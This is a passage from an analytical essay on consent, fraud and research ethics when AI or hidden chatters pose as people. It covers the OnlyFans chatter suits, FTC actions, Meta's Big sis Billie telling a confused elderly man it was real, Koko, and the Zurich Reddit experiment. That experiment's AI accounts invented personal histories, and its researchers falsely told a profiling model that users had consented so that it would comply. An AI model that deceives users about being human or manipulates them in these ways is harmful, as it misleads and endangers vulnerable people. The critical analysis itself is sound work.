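How their disagreement applies to a hidden AI depends on what the customer bought. The router customer is like the babysitter's employers, because she got what she paid for from someone she was misled about. Gorsuch would not call that fraud, and the majority would ask whether Daniel's being human was material to her purchase. A man who pays by the message to talk to a particular woman is more like the Yankees fan. He has a good argument under all three opinions, because he was paying for her attention.

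An older case, the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Takhalov* (2016), tests that conclusion. Florida nightclub owners had hired women to pose as tourists, meet visiting businessmen and bring them to the clubs to buy drinks. Prosecutors said that employees also lied about prices and forged signatures on card receipts, but told the jury that the women's lie alone was enough for fraud. The appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that a man who buys a woman a drink gets the drink and her company while he buys it, even if the bar is secretly paying her, whereas a bar that charges him for a rare bourbon and pours a cheap one has defrauded him.

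The judges also imagined a man who pretends his child is ill so that his neighbor will come over and change a dollar. They did not think this was fraud, but it would be if the dollar were counterfeit. In *Clarence*, Wills J had used counterfeit money as his example of a lie that leaves consent intact. Both views can be right, because a person can consent to a transaction and still be the victim of fraud.

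*Takhalov* is now weaker authority. The Supreme Court listed it among the decisions on the losing side of the dispute over economic loss, and a judge had already called its reasoning puzzling in 2019, as Frohock and Jiménez note in the *University of Miami Law Review*. Its distinction between the bargain and the lie that leads to it could still survive if courts adopt the stricter test of materiality, but it would not clearly protect someone selling fake conversations. The nightclubs sold drinks and used the women to attract customers, whereas a site that charges for messages from a woman is selling her attention. If someone else writes the messages, the seller has lied about what the customer is buying.

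### N.Z. v. Fenix

In July 2024, according to Justia's *Z. et al v. Fenix International Limited et al* (2024), five fans identified only by their initials filed a federal lawsuit in California against several agencies that manage creators' accounts and Fenix, the company behind OnlyFans.

Tushnet, in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat "chat scam" claims against OnlyFans*, summarizes the fans' allegations. They said agencies promised creators much more income without the work of talking to subscribers. The agencies hired chatters to impersonate the creators in private messages, gave them telemarketing-style scripts, and used special software that let a whole team run one account. Fans who thought they were confiding in one woman were sharing their photographs, videos and personal details with strangers. The fans said OnlyFans should have noticed because people were logging in to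 the same account from many different places, and one person could hardly have sent so many messages.

OnlyFans had encouraged fans to expect the real creator by promising "Direct message with this user" on its subscription page and mentioning "authentic relationships" in its published values. The judge nevertheless dismissed the first version of the complaint in December 2025, with permission to amend it, and dismissed most of the second on May 19, 2026. At this stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a legal claim, and nobody has yet proved who wrote the messages.

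Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post, blocked the claims that OnlyFans had merely allowed the scheme or failed to police it. It did not block claims about OnlyFans' own promises, but those failed on other grounds. The terms of service stated that they were the entire agreement, so the subscription page's promise of direct messages was not part of the contract. The terms also disclosed that creators might use third parties. According to Internet Cases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part*, the fraud claims also failed because the fans had not specified which statements each of them saw and relied on.

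The fans also argued that OnlyFans had broken its promise to provide its service with reasonable care and skill. The judge held that section 230 did not block this argument, but that the contract did not require OnlyFans to monitor accounts for impersonators. The fans also pointed to the tools OnlyFans gave creators for tracking fans' spending and leaving notes between shifts, but they had not explained how those tools were designed for deception. A racketeering claim failed because the fans had not shown that OnlyFans and the agencies ran a coordinated criminal enterprise.

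OnlyFans therefore won largely because of its written terms and the gaps in the fans' complaint. The judge did not hold that a fan who pays to talk to a creator gets what he paid for when a chatter replies. The ruling also does not cover the creators, the most obvious defendants, because the fans did not sue any of them. Goldman notes in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* that the terms describe each purchase as a contract between the fan and the creator. If a creator sells her own conversation and has someone else supply it, a fan could say that she misled him.

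One claim against the agencies survived, under the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which forbids video providers to disclose what an identifiable customer has watched. It survived because the fans alleged that they had given their full names and photographs of their faces in chats, and that the agencies let chatters see these along with the videos each fan had requested or viewed. The same claim against OnlyFans failed, partly because the fans had not adequately alleged that it knew about the disclosures. An earlier wiretapping claim had failed because the chatters read messages after they arrived and did not intercept them on the way.

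The judge permanently dismissed the racketeering and fraud claims and most of the contract claims. He allowed the fans to try again with two contract theories against OnlyFans and an unfair competition claim against the agencies. The unfair competition claim had failed because the fans did not identify the agencies' false statements. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

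A contract can also determine where a deceived fan has to sue, and few people would sue overseas over a monthly subscription. 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking* describes a complaint by two Illinois men who said they would not have subscribed, or would have paid less, had they known about the chatters. One of them had joined mainly for friendly conversation and to share photographs of his cooking, and became suspicious when the replies contradicted each other. Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, a federal judge in Illinois enforced a clause in the terms requiring fans to sue in England.

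### Replacing the chatters with software

The chatters in *N.Z.* were people, so the case has little direct bearing on AI. Goldman expects many more lawsuits as AI takes over online conversations that customers think they are having with humans. If an agency replaced its chatters with an AI system, some of the fans' claims would be stronger and others weaker.

The complaint about the conversation itself would be at least as strong if software wrote the replies. A fan whose messages went to a chatter did not reach the creator, but he did have a person's attention, though perhaps not the kind he wanted. With software he would not have even that. A fan who cared only about the creator would be equally disappointed by a chatter and a machine, and might even prefer the machine, since no stranger would have read his messages.

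The privacy claim is the only one the fans have so far won the right to pursue against the agencies, and automation would make it harder to bring. The statute forbids disclosure to "any person". If an agency's own software reads a fan's history and writes the replies, and no employee looks, the agency can argue that it has disclosed nothing to anyone, which might defeat the claim. The fan would have a better argument if the agency sent his history to an outside AI company, since a company can be a person in law.

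Fans would also find it harder to discover the deception if an AI system wrote the messages. The Illinois man noticed contradictions, which are likely when several people take turns posing as one woman. An AI system with access to the whole conversation could be more consistent. Without contradictions to point to, a fan would struggle to give the specific details of the fraud that American courts require at the start of a case.

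A company that runs its own persona would be easier to sue than OnlyFans was. Section 230 protects a website from liability for other people's words, and the company could not easily argue that its own bot's messages were someone else's. It could still copy OnlyFans's terms and say in the small print that some conversations are automated. Whether that would help depends on what else it told the user, and it would be a weak defense if the user had asked Lena directly whether she was real and been told yes.

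### Ashley Madison and NGL

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has taken action against two companies over fake messages without having to show what each customer saw. Under its general power to stop deceptive practices, it must show that a claim was material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Ashley Madison is a dating site for married people seeking affairs. Men could join for free but had to pay to send messages. Goldman recalls writing a law exam in 2013 about automated messages that the site used to goad men into paying to reply. In 2016 the FTC alleged that the operators had used fake profiles of women to turn free users into paying ones. The FTC brought the case after hackers published the details of millions of members, so much of the complaint concerned data security.

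NGL was an app for receiving anonymous messages from friends. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged in 2024 that the company sent users fake messages that seemed to come from real people, then sold them a subscription by falsely promising to reveal the senders. If so, the company charged users to identify senders it had made up.

| | Ashley Madison (2016) | NGL (2024) |
|---|---|---|
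| Alleged fakes | Profiles of women who did not exist | Anonymous messages that seemed to come from real people |
| What they helped to sell | Paid access, which men needed to send messages | A subscription that would supposedly identify the sender |
| Other allegations | Poor data security, and a $19 deletion service that did not delete everything | Marketing to children, false claims about AI moderation, and weekly charges that users had not agreed to |
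| Payment | About $1.6 million to the FTC and a group of states | $5 million |
| Other remedies | A data-security program and a ban on further misrepresentations | A ban on offering the app to anyone under 18 |

Both settlements also covered other serious allegations, so neither sum was for the fake messages alone. The settlements do show that a regulator can act where individual customers struggle. The FTC did not have to show which message each man on Ashley Madison had believed, whereas the OnlyFans fans lost their fraud claims partly for lack of that kind of detail. But customers have to wait for the agency to choose their case and then for the money. The FTC announced the process for claiming NGL refunds in January 2026, a year and a half after the settlement.

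Part of the NGL complaint did concern consent. According to the FTC, many users thought they were paying once when the company was charging them up to $9.99 every week "without users' knowledge and consent". A federal statute requires companies to get a customer's express informed consent before charging for this kind of subscription, and the complaint accused NGL of violating it. Users who agreed to pay once had not agreed to pay weekly, whatever they believed about their messages. The fake messages, by contrast, gave users a false reason to make a payment they did agree to.

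This part of the complaint may also have made refunds easier to win. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC's ordinary power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers, so the agency now often needs a more specific law, such as the one on subscriptions, to win refunds. The FTC may therefore find it harder to win refunds from a company that hides an AI but charges exactly what it said it would than from one that also hides a recurring fee.

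### Would it help to call the consent void?

None of these American results required a finding that consent to the whole transaction was void. In *Kousisis*, the company got the money because the officials agreed to the painting contracts. The FTC could settle with both companies without saying whether any customer's contract was binding. In the English cases about goods, an honest buyer had the handkerchiefs or the car, so it mattered whether the original contract was void. The chatter cases have no such buyer.

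A ruling that the contract was void might have hurt the fans, because they accused OnlyFans of breaking its promises and a void contract can't be breached. The ruling would have freed them from the clause saying that the terms were the whole agreement. It might not have freed them from the clause requiring them to sue in England, because American courts generally enforce such clauses unless the fraud concerned the clause itself. A fan who wants a refund is usually better off with a voidable contract, since he can choose whether to cancel it or sue for breach.

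A refund cannot make a stranger forget the fan's photographs and secrets. When he sends an intimate picture to a named creator, he addresses it to a real person, like the parcel for Bob in Manson's example, but a chatter opens it. He gave the creator permission to look at him, and she cannot extend that permission to a team of strangers on his behalf. The agency can reply that she gave it access to her account, but that only gives it her permission to read her mail.

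This is a better argument for void consent than any the fans could make about their money. The fan is closer to Lindsay than to the jeweler, having had one particular person in mind and never thought of the chatter. If the picture was part of a sexual exchange, an English prosecutor could also consider *Devonald*. But the video privacy claim, the only one to survive against the agencies, protects a fan's viewing history, so it would not cover a man who told a chatter about his marriage and never bought a video.

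## Meta's Big sis Billie: a labelled chatbot that said it was real

OnlyFans put its disclosure about third parties in its terms of service, while Meta labeled its chatbot Big sis Billie as AI in the chat window. The chatbot still told a confused 76-year-old man that it was real, and he died after setting out to meet it. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events for Reuters from the chat transcript and interviews with the man's family.

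### From a typo to an address

Thongbue Wongbandue worked as a chef until he had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the focus to work in a kitchen or cook at home. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost while walking in his neighborhood in Piscataway, New Jersey. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

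Meta made this chatbot itself, although users create most of the chatbots on its platforms. In 2023 it launched "Billie", an older-sister character with the face of the model Kendall Jenner. It deleted that persona within a year but kept a variant, Big sis Billie, on Facebook Messenger with a picture of a different young woman.

Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. His daughter, Julie, said that every reply after that was flirtatious and ended in heart emojis. The whole exchange was only about a thousand words long. At first he called Billie his sister and suggested that she visit him. The chatbot asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. In garbled messages, he said that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked her. When he wrote that he wasn't going to die before he met her, the chatbot said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly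 love".

He replied that they should wait and meet first. The chatbot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He suggested visiting her instead, and the chatbot said she was only a 20-minute drive away and could leave her apartment door unlocked. He wrote that he was going to have a heart attack, and repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" He then asked where she lived, and it gave him a door code and the address 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York.

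On March 25, 2025, he packed a suitcase. Linda pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city, but he brushed off her questions about whom he was visiting. Julie tried to dissuade him by phone, Linda hid his phone, and their son called the police. According to Linda, the officers said they couldn't stop him and could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. At 8:45 p.m. he set off for the station at a jog. About half an hour later he fell near a university parking lot, injuring his head and neck. He died on March 28, after three days on life support.

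### The labels on the screen and the rules behind them

A notice at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, and a blue check mark next to the profile picture. Meta says the check mark signals an authentic profile.

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Horwitz's companion article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. The rules placed no restrictions on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

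Meta's rules did sometimes require a chatbot to put a correction next to a falsehood. A chatbot could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the claim was untrue. If that requirement had applied to Billie, a correction would have appeared right beside "I'm REAL". But Meta did not generally require chatbots to be accurate, and the same rules allowed them to recommend healing crystals for advanced colon cancer.

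Nobody has shown that a Meta employee told Billie to claim to be human, and a gap in the rules is weaker evidence of an intention to deceive than such an instruction would be. But it is harder to believe that the company was unaware of the problem. In January 2025, two months before Wongbandue's death, Fortune (2025) described a Meta persona called "Grandpa Brian" that presented itself as a retired entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938. Four months after the death, Billie and other Meta personas were still suggesting meetings to a Reuters reporter and assuring him that they were real.

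### Whether a label cures a later lie

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", though Wongbandue had never asked whether she was. In a separate dispute that August, a spokesperson told Texas Scorecard, a news site, that users see clear disclaimers that the answers come from AI, not real people.

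The disclaimer is Meta's best defense because it applied to every message in the chat, including the false one. A theatergoer who has read the program isn't deceived when an actor says on stage that he is a doctor. Many people treat chatbots as fiction in the same way, and read "I'm REAL" as a character's line. They are like Millum and Bromwich's patient who already knew about the risk his doctor was hiding.

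But if the theatergoer has chest pains, finds the actor in the lobby and asks whether he is really a doctor, the program does not excuse the actor for saying yes. Wongbandue had never asked for romantic role-play, and he asked whether the chatbot was real because he was deciding whether to visit. A label can show people that they are about to read fiction, but it does not make a false answer to a sincere question part of that fiction.

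The label was also poorly suited to correcting the lie. The notice had scrolled out of sight, and it warned that messages might be inaccurate without stating that Billie did not exist. The false answer was recent and specific, and it addressed what he wanted to know. The screen still showed the small "AI", but it also showed Meta's mark of authenticity.

Software may not be able to distinguish a sincere question about whether a chatbot is real from a playful one, so the safer policy is to have the chatbot answer truthfully whenever anyone asks. A user who was only playing loses only a moment of make-believe.

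### A reasonable user and this user

Much of American law, including the FTC's test for deceptive claims, would judge Meta's label by its effect on a reasonable person. Meta could argue that a reasonable user would have noticed the letters "AI" and been suspicious of an apartment numbered 404, the error code for a missing web page.

One detail of the family's account counts against this argument. The day after the fall, Julie looked at the messages and told her mother, Linda, that Billie was an AI. Linda replied, "It's a what?" She was a retired hospital nurse with no reported impairment, and her reply suggests that the letters "AI" would have told her little. If so, a reasonable older user could have missed their meaning too.

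Whether Wongbandue consented depends more on what he believed than on what a reasonable user would have believed. If he thought he was agreeing to meet a woman, that is what he agreed to, even if a better-informed person would have realized Billie was a chatbot. What a reasonable user would have believed is relevant to whether Meta should be liable for his mistake, since a company can't guard against every odd belief.

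Even on that question, Meta had more evidence than the average user's beliefs, because Wongbandue had written in the chat that he was confused. Perhaps no employee read it, and a court might then say that the company did not know, particularly in a criminal case. But a company that uses software to hold its conversations shouldn't be blamed less than one whose clerk reads the same words and keeps flirting.

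### Impairment and deception

Wongbandue's decision to travel was doubtful for two independent reasons. His thinking was impaired, and the chatbot had given him a false answer.

If a real woman had invited him, he would not have been deceived, but his family would still have had reason to doubt that he could judge the risks of a night journey alone. It is uncertain whether he lacked the capacity to decide. No doctor had yet screened him for dementia, and the police evidently thought he was free to go. A person can also be capable of making some decisions but not others.

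People without any known impairment can make a similar mistake. *He traveled 2,000 km to meet the love of his life* (Ginzburg, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that a 49-year-old Brazilian construction worker fell in love with a woman he had met on social media. He sold his belongings and went to meet her, and learned only on arrival that she was an AI-generated character. If his judgment was otherwise sound, deception is enough to explain his journey.

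Julie thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred her father. If she is right, he would not have gone without the lie, and he was still able to act on the truth when he knew it. He ignored his wife, his daughter and the police on the day he left, but that doesn't show that she is wrong. None of them knew about Billie, so none of them could tell him that there was nobody to visit.

His impairment probably made the deception work better. To resist it, he had to remember a notice that had disappeared and trust a small "AI" label over the chatbot's direct claim that it was real. The impairment doesn't excuse Meta, just as a swindler isn't excused because his victim happened to be confused. But a clearer label protects only people who can understand and remember it, so protecting others requires a chatbot that doesn't invite them anywhere.

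### What he agreed to

Wongbandue agreed to chat with Billie and later to visit. Chatting needed little permission from him, but while doing it he revealed private facts about his health to Meta, believing he was confiding in a woman who liked him. Billie explicitly claimed to be real only after those disclosures, so any complaint about them would have to rest on the chatbot's human manner.

The false answer undermined his agreement to visit, because he was in doubt when the chatbot gave it and asked for the address afterwards. On Marchegiani's intention test, this is a much clearer failure than a polite chat with a help desk, because he meant to meet a woman who didn't exist. The lie also concerned the substance of the arrangement and not just its appeal, since the visit he had agreed to could not take place.

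Even so, calling his consent void achieves little, because Meta did nothing to him that required his consent. He didn't need anyone's permission to walk to the station, and the promised kiss never happened. The only permission that mattered for the visit was the one Billie gave him. If a stranger had lived at that address, he would have arrived believing he was welcome to let himself in.

His family would therefore have a better complaint about danger than about consent, because a false answer sent a vulnerable man out at night. Meta could reply, correctly, that he knew the ordinary risks of hurrying along a dark street and that the lie did not concern them, but he took those risks to get to a meeting that Meta's product had invented. A court would find it harder to decide whether Meta should have foreseen an injury of this kind. His messages about the stroke would help the family show that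 it should have.

No lawsuit over his death appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Since he died, courts have refused to let chatbot companies rely on section 230, the statute that protected OnlyFans from some of its users' claims, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Meta would have struggled to use that defence anyway, because it created Billie itself.

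### Changes that mostly protect children

Officials responding to the Reuters articles focused largely on a different part of Meta's rules, which had allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, but when the articles appeared in August 2025, it had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give adults false information or engage them in romantic role-play.

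In a letter to Meta dated August 19, the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) also focused on children, but it objected to rules that allowed images of elderly people being kicked as well. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an inquiry into Meta and the companion chatbot company Character.AI. He was concerned that users might mistake chatbots for qualified mental health providers and that the companies were exploiting users' data, according to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*. In January 2026, Meta said it would temporarily stop teenagers from using its AI characters, including users who claimed to be adults but whom its software classified as younger (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*, 2026).

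None of these steps would have stopped a 76-year-old from chatting with Billie. Robert Mahari of Stanford University had warned in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that anyone experiencing loneliness may be vulnerable, and he worried that policymakers would put too much emphasis on age limits. Laws that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI are more relevant to Wongbandue's case, but Billie was already labelled as AI.

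### Companion users who know it is an AI

Many people who sign up for an AI friend or partner know it is an AI. A woman who pays for an AI boyfriend and comes to love it has not mistaken it for a man, and she learns nothing new from a label that says it is an AI. Her attachment does not invalidate her consent either, because people often form strong feelings after a free choice and sometimes regret them. An objection to her consent would need a different basis.

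Age or illness may keep a person from judging what a relationship with a chatbot might do to them. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Character.AI says it prominently tells users that its characters are not real people. That is a reply to a charge of deception, but it doesn't show that a child could judge the risks.

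Users can also be deceived about a chatbot's qualifications. The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices* says her complaint includes evidence of a chatbot posing as a licensed therapist. Someone who knows he is talking to software might still believe that a professional body has approved it to treat him. This deception is closer to *Melin*, the case of the unqualified man who gave Botox injections, than to Billie's claim to be real.

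Some users know that a chatbot is an AI but believe that it is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses the Florida boy and a Belgian man who took his own life in 2023 after a chatbot seemed to promise to save the planet. It argues that both probably believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot could understand and keep its side of an arrangement. This is plausible but uncertain, since people can also act on words that move them without a settled belief about what produced them. If a company encourages the belief that its chatbot is conscious to sell subscriptions, a user could complain of deception even though she never took the chatbot for a human.

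Manipulation is harder to establish. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Reuters that companies can best keep people using a chatbot by exploiting their deepest wishes for attention and approval. That is a serious criticism of the business, but good novelists and attentive waiters appeal to some of the same desires. A stronger case for manipulation would show that a chatbot had distorted a particular user's beliefs and that she had acted on the distortion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses a similar criterion, counting a distortion as having taken effect if, for example, the user reports having booked a flight or quit a job because of it.

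Even users who know they are talking to an AI may not know what happens to their words. *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Meta planned to use people's conversations with its AI for advertising from December 16, 2025. A man who knows his companion is an AI and tells it about his failing marriage may not have agreed to let an advertiser profit from what he said.

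## Koko and the Reddit experiment: research on people who were not told

Researchers need a person's permission before they study her, and if they tell her nothing, she has not given it. She does not also have to show that someone misled her, as a customer complaining about a hidden chatbot usually does. Critics have accused two groups of using AI-written messages to study people without their permission: Koko, an online peer-support service, and a team from the University of Zurich that posted in a Reddit debating forum.

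### When researchers may stay silent

American research ethics starts from the principles in the Belmont Report, which federal regulations called the Common Rule put into practice. In *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) infer from one of these principles, respect for persons, that anyone who experiments on people without informed consent intends to violate their autonomy. People must consent to the study as well as to the conversation in which it takes place, and someone who posts on a forum and welcomes replies has agreed only to the conversation.

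Ethics boards can sometimes let researchers proceed without consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list the four conditions in the American rules:

1. The research poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life.
2. Doing without consent will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
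3. The researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise.
4. Where appropriate, the researchers give the subjects more information afterward.

A waiver of this kind justifies acting without consent, like the emergency in Bolinger's mug example, but it does not create consent. The justification depends on the research being valuable and low-risk, so it fails if the research was unnecessary or riskier than the board thought.

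Lying to subjects is harder to justify than withholding information from them. According to Krafft and colleagues, psychologists permit deception if its benefits justify it and the researchers eventually reveal it. Economists generally forbid it, mainly because people who expect tricks may behave differently in later, honest experiments. Surveys of economists and participants in their experiments found that both groups considered an outright lie less acceptable than an omission.

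Researchers can often get consent to a study while concealing one feature of it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to take part and then talked with an AI system that had a hidden incentive to influence them. They could refuse to join the study, but they could not refuse the hidden incentive specifically because they did not know about it. An ethics board had approved the concealment, and the researchers kept to low-stakes topics and revealed the incentive at the end of the session. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) recommends that consent forms tell participants they will chat with an AI and "not with a human". Researchers who want to withhold this information need explicit approval from an ethics committee.

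Debriefing, or telling subjects the truth afterward, should include a chance to keep their data out of the results. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people studied without their consent must have this chance. It is something like a buyer's right to cancel a voidable contract, although it can't undo a conversation that has already happened.

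### Koko: who knew about the bot

Koko's users describe a problem anonymously and receive a short reply from another user. On January 6, 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had tried using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He wrote that Koko had provided mental health support to about 4,000 people, and that humans had supervised the AI on about 30,000 messages. People rated the messages composed with AI significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and response times fell by half.

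Morris then wrote, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work" (quoted in Lethbridge, 2023, *Stephen*). Many readers took this to mean that Koko had hidden the machine's role from people in distress and told them later. The thread drew more than 8 million views, and academics, journalists and other technologists accused Morris of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent.

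Morris's later statements describe a less sinister experiment. The users who wrote the replies knew about the AI. Morris told Gizmodo that they could have Koko Bot generate a response, then edit, send or reject it. Recipients saw a notification that someone had replied, with the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that the notification gave no further details of the bot's role. Morris said that Koko had also explained the feature when users joined. Lethbridge reports that Morris later said the people who "learned" about the machine were himself and his team.

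If this is accurate, Koko did not conceal the AI, and the most quoted line in the thread described how the staff felt. The high ratings came from recipients who could see the notice. Morris told Gizmodo that Koko stopped the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile".

The notice still fell well short of informed consent. "Written in collaboration with" could describe a program that corrects a helper's spelling or one that composes the entire reply. The notice also arrived with the reply, after the recipient had described her problem, and left out Koko's comparison of ratings and response times. A good explanation at sign-up could have filled these gaps, but only for users who read and remembered it when they needed help.

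According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023), Morris said both that users had known about the experiment and consented to it, and that neither was necessary because they had accepted the standard user agreement. The second defense is much weaker. Clicking "accept" on a user agreement may allow a company to change its service, but it does not make a person looking for help with depression an informed research subject. Facebook's defenders made a similar argument in 2014, after the company manipulated more than 689,000 people's news feeds to study their moods. They cited its data use policy, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*.

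The Common Rule mainly governs research that the American government funds or conducts, so a service like Koko may have no legal duty to follow it. Even if it had no such duty, Koko would have had trouble meeting the rule's conditions for a waiver. It was already showing recipients a notice, so it could hardly claim that a clearer one was impracticable. The risk was also hard to call minimal, even with a human checking each reply, because the recipients had come for mental health support.

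### Sympathy with an AI label

Morris wrote that simulated empathy feels "weird, empty". Psychologists have tested a version of this claim in controlled experiments by varying who or what people believe wrote a supportive message.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, tested the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who was said to have written it. Participants described a situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a human or an AI, with a label that named its source either truly or falsely. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. These two effects cannot be separated in Koko's ratings, because its AI-assisted messages differed from the others in both wording and label.

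*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote the replies, and the researchers labeled them as coming from a human or an AI. Participants found replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human author had used AI, and they also rated the replies lower. This result is the most relevant to Koko, which notified recipients that a person and a bot had worked together.

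The penalty is not always large enough to make people prefer a human reply. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written what. But those readers were judging replies to other people's troubles, and someone who is upset may care more about whether another person has read her message.

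These studies are good evidence that human authorship is material to people who seek sympathy, since they value the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. They are weaker evidence on the but-for test, which is whether people would have refused had they known. The drop in value also doesn't establish what people thought they were agreeing to, and the same was true of the sales calls that lost buyers after disclosure. A woman might find a reply less moving once she knows an AI drafted it and still be glad she received it. Another might have posted only because she wanted a person to know what she was going through, and she would have refused a reply drafted by an AI.

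Neither woman needs to prove materiality to complain about being a research subject, because Koko needed permission to study them regardless of who wrote the replies. The experiments help to show what a proper request should have included, since a researcher who knows that people care about authorship has a reason to tell them about it.

### Invented survivors on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich replied to these posts with AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

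According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models generated 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account published the winner after an average delay of about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the personalized kind, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

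The accounts also claimed personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces comments from accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which moderators released with Reddit's authorization. In 657 of these (42.9%), the account claimed a personal identity or experience to strengthen its argument.

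These were false claims to be human, made without anyone asking. Responsibility is also clearer here than it was with Meta's chatbot Billie. The Zurich researchers said that one of them had reviewed every comment before posting it, so by their account a person read and approved "I was 15".

Reports of the total vary. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the figure as 1,783. The draft paper covers replies to 1,061 posts but analyzes only 478, because the researchers discarded posts that someone later deleted. It reports these results:

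| Who wrote the comment | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | The post and guesses about the poster | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | The post alone | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, in the forum's style | Training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

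The AI comments were three to six times as successful as the human ones. The most intrusive part of the experiment was profiling the posters' ethnicity and politics without their permission, and it had no clear benefit. The personalized comments did about one percentage point better than the generic ones, well within the margin of error.

The comparison with humans has weaknesses too. Discarding more than half of the posts could have distorted the results if people who deleted their posts were harder to persuade. A delta also shows only that someone said they had changed their mind, in a forum that rewards open-mindedness, and the change might not last until the next day. Some of the AI accounts' success may have come from their invented biographies, since a human who posed as a rape survivor might also win more arguments. The biographies are unlikely to explain all of it, because Jaidka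 and Ahmed found that the AI accounts relied more on outside sources, and less on personal experience, than human commenters did.

### What the ethics committee had said

The draft paper stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's opinions were only recommendations, so the researchers could go ahead without following them.

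The researchers did not follow at least two of the ethics committee's recommendations. They told participants nothing during the experiment, and they posted undisclosed AI comments in a forum that banned them. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also said that the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. If so, nobody had reviewed the part of the study that involved profiling.

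The researchers made another false statement in their instructions to the profiling model. They told it that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", probably because they expected it to refuse otherwise. The false statement deceived no human subject, but it shows that the researchers knew the task called for informed consent.

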